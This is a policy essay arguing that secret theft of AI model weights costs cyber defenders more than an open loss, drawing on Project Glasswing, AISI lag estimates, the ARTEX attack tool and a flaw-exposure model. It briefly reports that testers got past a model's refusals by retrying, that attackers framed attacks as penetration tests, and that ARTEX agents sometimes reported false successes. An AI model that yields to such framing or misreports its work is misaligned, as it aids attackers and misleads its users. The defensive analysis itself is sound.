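# Why secret theft of AI model weights costs defenders more than an open loss of the same lead

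## Model weights, early access and the time defenders have to prepare

A company that builds an AI model with a dangerous skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, usually has that skill to itself for some months before competitors catch up. In that time it can lend the model to the people who protect banks, hospitals and power grids, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have an equally strong tool. Anyone who steals the model ends that head start early. Defenders can react if they learn of the theft, but otherwise they will go on preparing as if they still had the time they have lost. The claim that a secret theft does more damage than an open loss of the same months rests on this difference.

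### Weights, hosted models and open weights

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with the text a user types. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs well, and the finished weights hold everything the model has learned. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters (roughly another word for weights), according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive. Training a model takes a great many specialised chips, but running it takes far fewer, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do so.

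Most customers never hold the weights. They use the model through an API, which sends their text to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and returns only the answer. The developer can therefore look for signs of misuse, block requests, ban customers or take the model out of service.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers, because it publishes the weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer can then no longer monitor or ban every user, and that nobody can recall the copies on private machines. Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, and the published weights retain that training, but it is a weak protection. Someone who has the weights can often reverse it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another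 Chinese open-weight model, declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

Running such a model is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either of two closed models from the American developer Anthropic. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model's, except that nobody else has the copy and perhaps nobody else knows of it.

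### The defensive window

The defensive window is the time between when defenders first use a capability, or get clear warning of it, and when the first hostile actor obtains it. The idea draws heavily on the work of the policy researcher Helen Toner. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI out of malicious hands by controlling chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that the danger is real and does not object to the measures themselves, but she objects to the aim of indefinitely preventing the spread of such models.

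The objection is about cost. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, gets cheaper from the moment someone first reaches it. Chips deliver more computation for the same money, researchers find training methods that need less computation, and latecomers can train their models on the leader's outputs (known as distillation). Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The research group Epoch AI found a shorter interval in August 2025. According to the summary in its *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

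Toner compares this with a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would grow more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

Controls can give society time to prepare while it knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer". She suggests using it to teach the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they should expect, build defensive software with the best models available, and plan for recovery after a major attack. She also lists defenses against biological weapons, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and producing vaccines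 faster. Much of this doesn't require AI. Toner stresses that she is not a specialist in either field and offers the lists only as a sketch.

Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay its end, the date on which a capability becomes widely available, as companies already do when they keep a new model private for months. The other is to start it earlier by seeing the capability coming sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Theft of weights directly undermines the first method, and Toner describes stopping China from stealing American frontier models as an aim not far from her own position.

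Toner's buffer lasts until a capability is widely available, but the defensive window closes when the first hostile actor has it. A state that steals a model and keeps it to itself therefore closes the window at once, even though the buffer against criminals and terrorists continues. Toner also warns that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which could cut preparation short without any theft.

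*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) had made the general case a year before. It argued that as development costs fall, it becomes less feasible to manage risk only by restricting what models can do and who may use them. Society also has to adapt, which the paper defines as reducing the harm that follows from the spread of AI while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". The definition is useful for separating these two kinds of policy, but an organisation that plans this way takes as given a schedule of diffusion that a theft changes.

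### Project Glasswing

The fullest attempt so far to use a defensive window began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had already used it to find thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

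Anthropic gave defenders access to the model instead of selling it. The recipients were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, six other launch partners and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Its stated reason was that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to actors with no commitment to using them safely.

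Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the roughly 50 first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This is the company's own tally, and a separate scan of open-source software gives reason for some caution about severity ratings assigned by the model. In that scan, reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% deserved the rating. Mozilla provides better evidence for the value of early access. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. The slow step was now confirming and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

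On 2 June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the head start to end within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), when many other AI developers would have models of this class. It warned that some of them might release their models without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations for access to its own stronger models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

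The defenders' early access was interrupted. On 12 June, Red Hot Cyber reports, Anthropic suspended all Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5, the successor model, because a US export-control directive required it. By late summer the programme was expanding again. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), dated 21 August, announced that Anthropic was letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and setting aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and that security vendors would build the model into their products. Most of these new users would receive a suggested patch or a security alert but could not query the model directly. Anthropic can impose this restriction only because the weights stay on servers that it or its partners control. On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger verification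 programme with three levels of access.

The length of the window therefore depends on the defender. All defenders had the public warning of 7 April, and the first partners also had the tool. Organisations that joined in June waited eight weeks for it, and business customers who got it in August waited more than four months.

### How far behind the rivals are

Anthropic's figure of 6 to 12 months was a judgement about its competitors. Other organisations have measured how far competitors trail, mostly by testing open-weight models, which any attacker can download.

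Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its measure combines results from many benchmarks into one index of general ability. AISI measured the lag in hacking ability and published its results in July. It matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step network attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

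AISI cautioned that these results do not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Results from the next open models are mixed. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered its later model, GLM-5.3, so capable at hacking that it held the weights back for two weeks in August to strengthen its safety controls.

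Epoch AI's 16 October estimate of GLM-5.3's lag on hacking tasks is six to seven months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while six or seven months before is January or February, when it was not yet public. The estimates therefore differ on whether attackers can already download something close to the model that Glasswing was meant to stay ahead of.

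The time defenders have to prepare depends partly on which AI skill is in question, and it seems to be running out first for the discovery of flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reproduces Z.ai's own scores, which put GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 at detecting flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) and well behind at building working attacks from them (54.4% against 78.0%). Anthropic's tests found a much smaller difference at that second task, with success rates of 12% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. When the security firm Irregular tested whole attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

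These estimates can err in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underrate open models, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of them. Even with better tests, release dates would show only when everyone can have a capability. A government or company may hold a model for months before it publishes anything, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview for several weeks before April. The lag of open models therefore indicates the latest date by which hostile actors would have a capability, but not the earliest.

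Closed competitors can be even quicker. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. Defenders still had time to prepare because OpenAI also kept its weights private.

A theft can remove only as much lead as the developer still has. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and global risks, puts China's best models six and a half months behind America's on general tests and cites an estimate that computing power alone would leave them about 13 months behind. It also cites a finding by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. If American companies stopped distillation, stolen weights would save a thief more time than they do now. If the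 lead is 4 to 7 months, which is AISI's figure, a theft on the day a model appears removes all of it, and a theft five months later removes at most two months.

### The claim in four premises

The loss looks modest when measured this way. The argument that secrecy adds further harm has four premises.

1. **A theft can go unnoticed.** Copying leaves the original where it was. The developer's service keeps running and no customer sees a difference, so someone has to detect the copying itself or infer it later from what the thief does.

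2. **Defenders set their pace by an expected date.** Dates are certainly in circulation. Besides Anthropic's forecast there is the warning by leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that the world is only months away from AI models dramatically accelerating cyber threats, which Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June. Whether a water company schedules its repairs by such statements is another matter, and the warnings alone cannot settle it.

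3. **Notice would change what defenders do.** After news of a theft, an operator could disconnect exposed systems or install patches without the usual weeks of testing. The developer could act too. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release for want of safeguards against misuse, and that reason loses some of its force once an adversary has the model, though other attackers would still lack it. If defenders are already working as fast as they can and have no other measures in reserve, the news is worth nothing to them and secrecy costs them nothing.

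4. **Holding the weights ends the developer's oversight of use.** A thief with a private copy sends no requests through the API, so the developer has nothing to inspect or refuse. The same is true after an open loss of the weights, but there defenders at least know that the developer can no longer watch for them. After a secret theft they may take the absence of suspicious requests as a sign that no attacker has the capability yet.

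## Covert theft and visible diffusion: what exactly is being compared

A secret theft differs from the ordinary, visible spread of a capability in three ways. The developer loses exclusive possession sooner than it otherwise would have. Usually only one new holder gains the model, whereas an open release makes it available to anyone with enough computing power. Defenders learn of a release at once but may learn of a theft late or never. The claim that secrecy does extra damage concerns only this third difference. If the date of the loss or the number of holders also differs between the cases compared, their effects can't be separated from the effect of secrecy.

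The fair way to isolate the effect of secrecy is to compare a secret theft with an identical one, by the same state on the same day, that defenders learn of immediately. Suppose a foreign state steals a model on 1 September, and rivals would have published an equally good one on 1 December. Comparing the theft with no theft at all counts harm that secrecy didn't cause, because the state would have gained three months with the model even if the developer had announced the theft that afternoon. Comparing it with an open release on 1 September may make the theft look mild, because a release would also have equipped every criminal group that could rent the chips.

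### Lost lead and cost of secrecy

Lost lead is the number of months of exclusive possession that a theft removes, counted up to the date when rivals would have matched the stolen model anyway. In the example it is three months. The count is the same even if the developer has a much better model by that date. The ability to break into a hospital's network is a fixed level of capability in Toner's sense, and it stays dangerous however far the best models have advanced.

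The cost of secrecy is the harm from an unnoticed loss minus the harm from the same loss, to the same holder on the same date, when defenders know of it. Let N be the harm with no theft, K the harm from a theft that defenders know about, and S the harm from a secret one. Then

S − N = (K − N) + (S − K)

A secret theft does two kinds of harm, one from losing the lead early and one from the secrecy itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hospitals would suffer 10 serious break-ins over the following year with no theft, 40 after an announced theft and 55 after a secret one. Losing the lead early then adds 30 break-ins, and secrecy adds another 15. The lost lead is three months whether or not anyone announces the theft, so counting only the months would leave out those 15.

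The equation is true for any numbers, so it cannot show how much secrecy harms defenders, or whether it harms them at all. If defenders have no measures in reserve, S equals K. S could even be smaller than K if the thief uses the model more freely once there is no secret to protect.

In this comparison, defenders know of a loss once they know that a hostile actor has the model and roughly what it can do, even if they don't know who took it. The notice delay is the time from the theft until they learn this, and it matters most before rivals publish something equally good. After that, defenders can see that attackers have the capability, whether or not anyone discovers the theft. In the example, secrecy can mislead defenders for about three months at most. The harm can last longer, because an intruder who entered a network in October may still be there in January.

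### Seven ways to lose an exclusive capability

In public debate, people often confuse covert theft with several other events that resemble it. The table sorts these events by date, holders and knowledge.

| Event | When exclusive possession ends | Who gains the capability | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | On a date the publisher chooses | Anyone with enough computing power | Everyone |
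| A rival's independent catch-up | On the date from which lost lead is measured, so the lost lead is zero | The rival, and its customers if it sells access | Only the rival until it announces the model, then everyone |
| Distillation | Sooner than the imitator could have managed alone | The imitator, in part; anyone, if it publishes the weights | The imitator, and the developer if it spots the pattern; others after a release |
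| Public leak of weights | On the day of the leak | Anyone who downloads a copy | Everyone, once the news spreads |
| Misuse of a customer account | When the misuse starts, until the developer cuts it off | Whoever controls the account | The intruders, until someone notices |
| Theft known only to the developer | On the day of the theft | The thief | The thief and the developer |
| Theft known only to the thief | On the day of the theft | The thief | The thief |

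An open release and a public leak differ mainly in who chose when the model became public. In both cases, many parties have the model, and defenders can download it to find out what they face.

A rival can catch up independently, either openly or in secret. If a rival company sells its new model, defenders can see that it has caught up. If a military laboratory builds an equally good model and tells nobody, no lead is lost, because nobody stole anything and the laboratory caught up when it would have anyway. But defenders know as little as they would after a covert theft and could suffer in the same way, so the harm from secrecy is not specific to theft. Theft also lets a rival catch up earlier, on a date that defenders cannot estimate by watching how fast rivals improve.

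Whatever its legal or moral status, distillation differs from weight theft because the copier does not obtain the weights. Officials have blurred this distinction. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both described distillation as "stealing" after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The effect of distillation on the lead is hard to calculate. As Transformer points out, nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own work. But the result of the copying was at least visible in this case, since anyone could test Kimi K3 after its release.

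Misuse of an account can be as secret as a theft, at least for a while, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. The Next Web adds that the group kept using the model regularly and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. The next day Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor's systems, as CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported, and said it had found no sign that its own systems were compromised.

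The public therefore learned of the access two weeks after it began, and did so because the users talked to a journalist. If this group had been hostile, the defensive window would have closed on the day it opened. But these reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still end the access once it knew. Someone who had stolen the weights would have little reason to demonstrate the model to a reporter.

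### Why a theft can be covert when the developer knows

The developer may discover a theft and keep quiet about it. Someone on the defending side then knows, but most people who rely on the defensive window still do not.

A hospital's managers might read Anthropic's forecast that other developers will have similar models between December 2026 and June 2027, and decide to replace the software on some old scanners in November. If an adversary stole the model in August, the replacement comes too late. The developer's security team may have known about the theft since the first week, but it does not run the hospital's network. Only the hospital can disconnect the scanners, replace the software sooner or pay someone to watch the network at night, and its managers will not take on that expense without a reason.

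A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software faces a similar choice. Project Glasswing found flaws faster than people could confirm and repair them, so a maintainer has to decide which to fix first and how long to test each repair. A flaw that nobody else is likely to find before spring can wait until a more troublesome bug is fixed, but not if an attacker already has the model that found the flaw.

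Even if it keeps the theft secret, the developer can close the hole the thief used, pass on flaw reports faster, give more organisations access to the model or press its partners to hurry without explaining why. These measures would reduce the harm from secrecy, but they would mostly help organisations that already deal with the developer, and even those would have to guess how urgent the matter was. A company that does not normally rush out untested patches may not do so just because a supplier urges it to hurry.

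A theft can therefore be visible to one defender and covert to another on the same day. For example, the developer might tell a few launch partners in confidence while the hospital and the volunteer keep to their old schedules. For this reason, the definition of covert theft depends on whether the defenders who rely on the window know of the loss, and the notice delay runs until they learn of it.

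### ARTEX, an attack tool that spread in public

The history of ARTEX, a program that anyone could download from the summer of 2026, shows how much observers can learn about a capability that spreads openly. The program's stated purpose is penetration testing, in which specialists attack a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents pursue it with little further help.

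The main public account is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November. According to the alert, ARTEX has no AI model of its own, and users connect it to an outside one, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. The spread of ARTEX therefore gave people a way to get more hacking out of models they could already rent or download, and involved no loss of weights. This is close to Toner's worry about new techniques that make models already in circulation more dangerous.

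Press accounts differ on when Artex appeared. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. The FBI alert dates its release on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to July and the earliest known malicious use to August or earlier. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* puts the release in late July.

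#### What observers could see

Outsiders could count ARTEX control panels because many users left them open to the internet. The FBI put the number of exposed consoles at more than 1,600 in early November, a figure Greig traces to Censys, a company that scans the internet. Censys had published a slightly lower count on 5 November, finding 1,465 machines with an open console, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. About 650 of those machines were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which left roughly 815 installations that looked distinct.

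None of these figures is a count of attackers. UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* relays a caution from Censys researcher Silas Cutler that some installations may belong to legitimate testers. About a tenth of the 1,465 machines also ran at least one other tool that Censys classes as a threat, which makes innocent use less likely on those machines. ARTEX also works without an exposed console, so the true number of installations is probably much higher. The count is rough, but it gave defenders a sense of scale, which nobody could get for a stolen model on a thief's private servers.

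Analysts who examined installations under attackers' control could also identify the models, which were mostly Chinese, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, their fairly low price and the absence of visible refusals when a user presents an attack as a penetration test. A defender who knows this can try the same models on its own systems. Attackers also used closed models. In one campaign against South Korean financial companies, the attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek Flash model but also ran Anthropic's Claude Code and Grok, TechRadar reports. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal other people's access credentials for AI models and then using the stolen accounts to pay for further attacks, according to Greig. The companies that run those models have some chance of noticing such large-scale account misuse.

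The security firm CrowdStrike described the South Korean campaign on 7 October. Microsoft linked ARTEX to a second large attack later that month, and India's national cyber response team warned financial and cryptocurrency firms on 4 November. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* notes that the FBI put no restriction on sharing its alert and asked victims to report intrusions.

The FBI also told defenders what to do. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, and NDTV Profit list the main recommendations:

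- make an inventory of every application that faces the internet, including neglected ones;
- allow cloud administration only from trusted networks;
- give each application no more permissions than it needs;
- limit how many requests business systems will accept in a given time;
- search for passwords and keys left exposed by mistake;
- preserve login and audit records, then remove any credentials an intruder has added.

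Almost all of this is standard advice that a careful organisation would have followed before ARTEX existed. The alert added a reason to follow it now, and to start with the supplier portals, employee applications and old services that ARTEX is good at finding.

#### The harm happened anyway

This openness did not prevent serious damage. The attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Attackers also used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments. The security firm Huntress found that at least 162 of these were compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, and ConnectWise took several of its cloud services offline. iAfrica also reports that South Korean police arrested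 seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, in which the group stole about 8.2 million records.

Speed was part of the problem, as some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic and may well set off alarms, but the FBI warns that defenders have little time to coordinate a response before the attacker has finished. ARTEX is also cheap to use. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found agents running large attacks for a few hundred dollars, although the agents still often failed and sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

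The warnings were also late. The code was public from July, but it was not yet publicly known that criminals were using it. Censys later established that an attacker in the South Korean campaign had left files exposed on the internet since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings. The FBI alert came more than three months after the code's release. So even though the code was public, part of the harm occurred before the warnings. No one could reverse the spread once they came. The developer took the code down on 8 October, but modified copies, archived versions and a paid edition kept circulating.

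We cannot use the ARTEX case to measure how much harm secrecy adds, because it differs from a covert theft in its date, its many users and the kind of thing that spread. Nobody knows how much damage the same attackers would have done if no one had identified their tool. But the case does show that K, the harm when defenders know, can be large, so an argument that treats an announced theft as nearly harmless would overstate what secrecy adds.

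#### What defenders do with a warning

A public warning also has to lead to the right action, but the FBI alert caused confusion. It spread widely on social media on 17 November, during a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the air traffic system, and many people wondered whether the failures were connected to it. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports that, according to an FBI official, there appeared to be no connection. A general warning can also send many organisations to the same few specialists, and Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) cautions that some may not get immediate help from their preferred incident-response firm when attacks surge.

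Other warnings cannot easily reach the people responsible. Censys counted about 134,000 industrial control systems on the open internet in early 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). Around 70% were on consumer or mobile networks, where registration records name the network company rather than the equipment's operator.

The same scans provide some evidence on whether news makes defenders move faster. Owners of exposed servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product, upgraded at a median rate of 1.9% a month. Then the American cyber agency CISA listed two critical Cleo flaws as under active attack, and a ransomware gang claimed responsibility for break-ins. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers that reappeared in the scans were running a newer version. By contrast, owners of servers running Jenkins, a tool for building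 software, upgraded at a steady 5% to 9% a month and hardly reacted when researchers disclosed new flaws.

The contrast is suggestive, though the two products have different users and maintenance habits. Cleo's customers had learned that criminals were attacking the product they owned and that an upgrade would help. Defenders who heard that someone had stolen an AI model would not learn which product was at risk or what patch to install, so the news might move them less than the Cleo warning moved Cleo's customers, unless it came with specific instructions.

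## How defenders keep to a deadline that has already passed

An organisation with more security work than staff decides what to fix first and how many people to hire partly by when it expects the danger to arrive. A water company that expects attackers to have a model like Mythos in eight months can wait until the spring shutdown to fix the control software at its pumping stations, hire two contractors instead of ten, and test each patch for a fortnight before installing it. If attackers secretly steal such a model sooner, the company keeps to these plans because it doesn't know that the danger has already arrived.

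By convention, people who find a software flaw publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws its models find. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn of the flaw, but it protects them only if no attacker finds the flaw independently. A thief who has the model that found the flaw has a good chance of finding it too. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have already seen other researchers find several of the same flaws that AI tools identified, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

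If the water company learned of a theft, it could pay staff to work nights and weekends, secure its internet-facing systems first, and run the pumping stations by hand for a few weeks. Its suppliers could issue emergency patches for products they no longer support.

### A model of the delay

A simple model with invented numbers can show how much a delay in learning of the theft might matter. Suppose R flaws remain unfixed on the day of the theft, and defenders learn of it L months later. They fix r flaws a month at their ordinary pace and c a month in an emergency. Exposure is the number of unfixed flaws multiplied by the months for which the thief could exploit them. One flaw left open for six months and six flaws left open for one month both count as six flaw-months.

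Until the news arrives, the number of open flaws falls steadily from R to R − rL. Adding up the open flaws over those L months gives RL − rL²/2. Defenders then fix the remaining R − rL flaws at the emergency pace, which takes (R − rL)/c months. On average half of the remaining flaws are open during that time, so this stage adds (R − rL)²/(2c). The total is

Exposure = RL − rL²/2 + (R − rL)²/(2c)

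The formula holds for delays of up to R/r months, by which time the defenders would have finished anyway.

Suppose there are 800 flaws and defenders expect rivals to catch up in eight months. They fix 100 flaws a month, which is just fast enough, and could fix 200 a month in an emergency.

| Notice delay (months) | Flaws still open when the news arrives | Exposure (flaw-months) | Part that secrecy adds |
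|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 1 | 700 | 1,975 | 375 |
| 3 | 500 | 2,575 | 975 |
| 6 | 200 | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| 8 (no notice) | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |

Without a theft, the exposure would be zero, because defenders would fix the last flaw just as rivals caught up. A theft that everyone hears of at once causes 1,600 flaw-months of exposure, all from losing the lead early. A theft that nobody notices causes 3,200, half from the early loss and half from the secrecy.

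Each further month that defenders don't know about the theft adds exposure at a rate of (R − rL)(1 − r/c), where R − rL is the number of flaws still open and 1 − r/c is the share of emergency capacity left unused. In the example, the rate starts at 400 flaw-months a month and drops to 250 after three months and 50 after seven. About half of the extra exposure caused by secrecy builds up in the first ten weeks, and discovering the theft in the sixth month prevents little of it.

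The early loss and the secrecy add equal exposure only if defenders can double their pace in an emergency. In this model, secrecy accounts for a share of 1 − r/c of the exposure that a never-noticed theft adds, where r is the normal pace and c is the emergency pace. If defenders could speed up only from 100 flaws a month to 125, the share would be a fifth. The share does not depend on when rivals catch up. Suppose they publish an equally good model after five months, sooner than expected, and defenders then fix the last 300 flaws at double pace. Exposure is 225 flaw-months with no theft, 1,600 with an announced theft and 2,975 with a secret one, so the early loss and the secrecy each add 1,375.

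The model assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous and that the thief can exploit every one from the first day, although a thief who wants to stay hidden may hold back. Turning flaws into working attacks also takes time, but perhaps not much. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased AI model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for about ten days. According to Hackaday, this produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million in computing credits. Those exploits give full control only to an intruder who already has some access to the machine, so the thief would first need another way to get that access.

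### When defenders are already working flat out

If defenders are already fixing flaws as fast as they can, c equals r and the factor 1 − r/c is zero. Exposure is then 3,200 flaw-months whether they learn of the theft at once or never, so secrecy adds no exposure through this channel. This is the main objection to the argument, and the record of Project Glasswing partly supports it.

By late May, confirming and repairing flaws had become the slow step. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. Anthropic said the patch count was also low because most of the reports were recent and some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

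The backlog then grew. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's 26,153 findings with its public ledger of disclosed flaws after almost five months. He found 202 repairs, and fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer. People have to check each finding before Anthropic reports it, which the company called the "rate limiting step". *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, the security firm where Garrity works, put the November totals at 37,966 findings and 217 repairs. That was nearly 12,000 more findings and 15 more repairs than in September.

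These counts make the defenders look slower than they are. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger covers only the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the repair isn't in the ledger. Even the figures for open-source software conflict, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. This makes the record hard for outsiders to judge. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained about the withheld details in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026).

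Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a weaker model than Mythos. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November release, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. So the assumption that c equals r may be roughly true for a volunteer who maintains a library in their spare time, but it is doubtful for a large company that can move engineers from other work. Microsoft's customers still have to test and install the patches, and their capacity to do so may now be the limit.

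#### Measures that remain

Defenders who can't repair flaws any faster can still fix the ones intruders can reach from the internet first. Suppose that 200 of the 800 flaws are reachable this way, and that these are spread evenly through the repair queue. At 100 repairs a month in the planned order, the reachable flaws contribute 800 flaw-months of exposure. If defenders fix them first, they contribute 200. The total for all flaws stays at 3,200, so the model would not show this benefit.

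Defenders ought to patch the most dangerous flaws first, but they often judge danger by whether anyone is already exploiting a flaw. CISA's list of exploited flaws contains only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 that received a public identifier in 2026, and Hackaday advises overloaded administrators to start with those. When CISA added an OpenSSH flaw to the list on 9 November, federal agencies had three days to patch it. The list is a good guide to attacks that somebody has noticed. But a thief who breaks into a few carefully chosen networks may never cause a flaw to be listed, and the flaws used in those attacks would remain a low priority.

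The severity ratings that come with AI findings are a poor guide to which flaws are dangerous. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. News of a theft would not identify the dangerous flaws either, but it would give defenders a reason to act on serious flaws without waiting for signs of attack.

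Stopgaps can also reduce exposure while a patch is pending. In October, the Linux kernel's developers fixed a flaw that let an outsider attack a server without logging in. At the end of the month, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, were still preparing their own versions of the fix. Hackaday explained how administrators could switch off the networking feature that exposed the flaw and restart the programs that used that feature. Red Hat and AlmaLinux published firewall rules that blocked the unusual traffic an attack required. In the model, stopgaps that protect a quarter of the open flaws until they are repaired would cut exposure from 3,200 to 2,400 flaw-months without any extra repairs.

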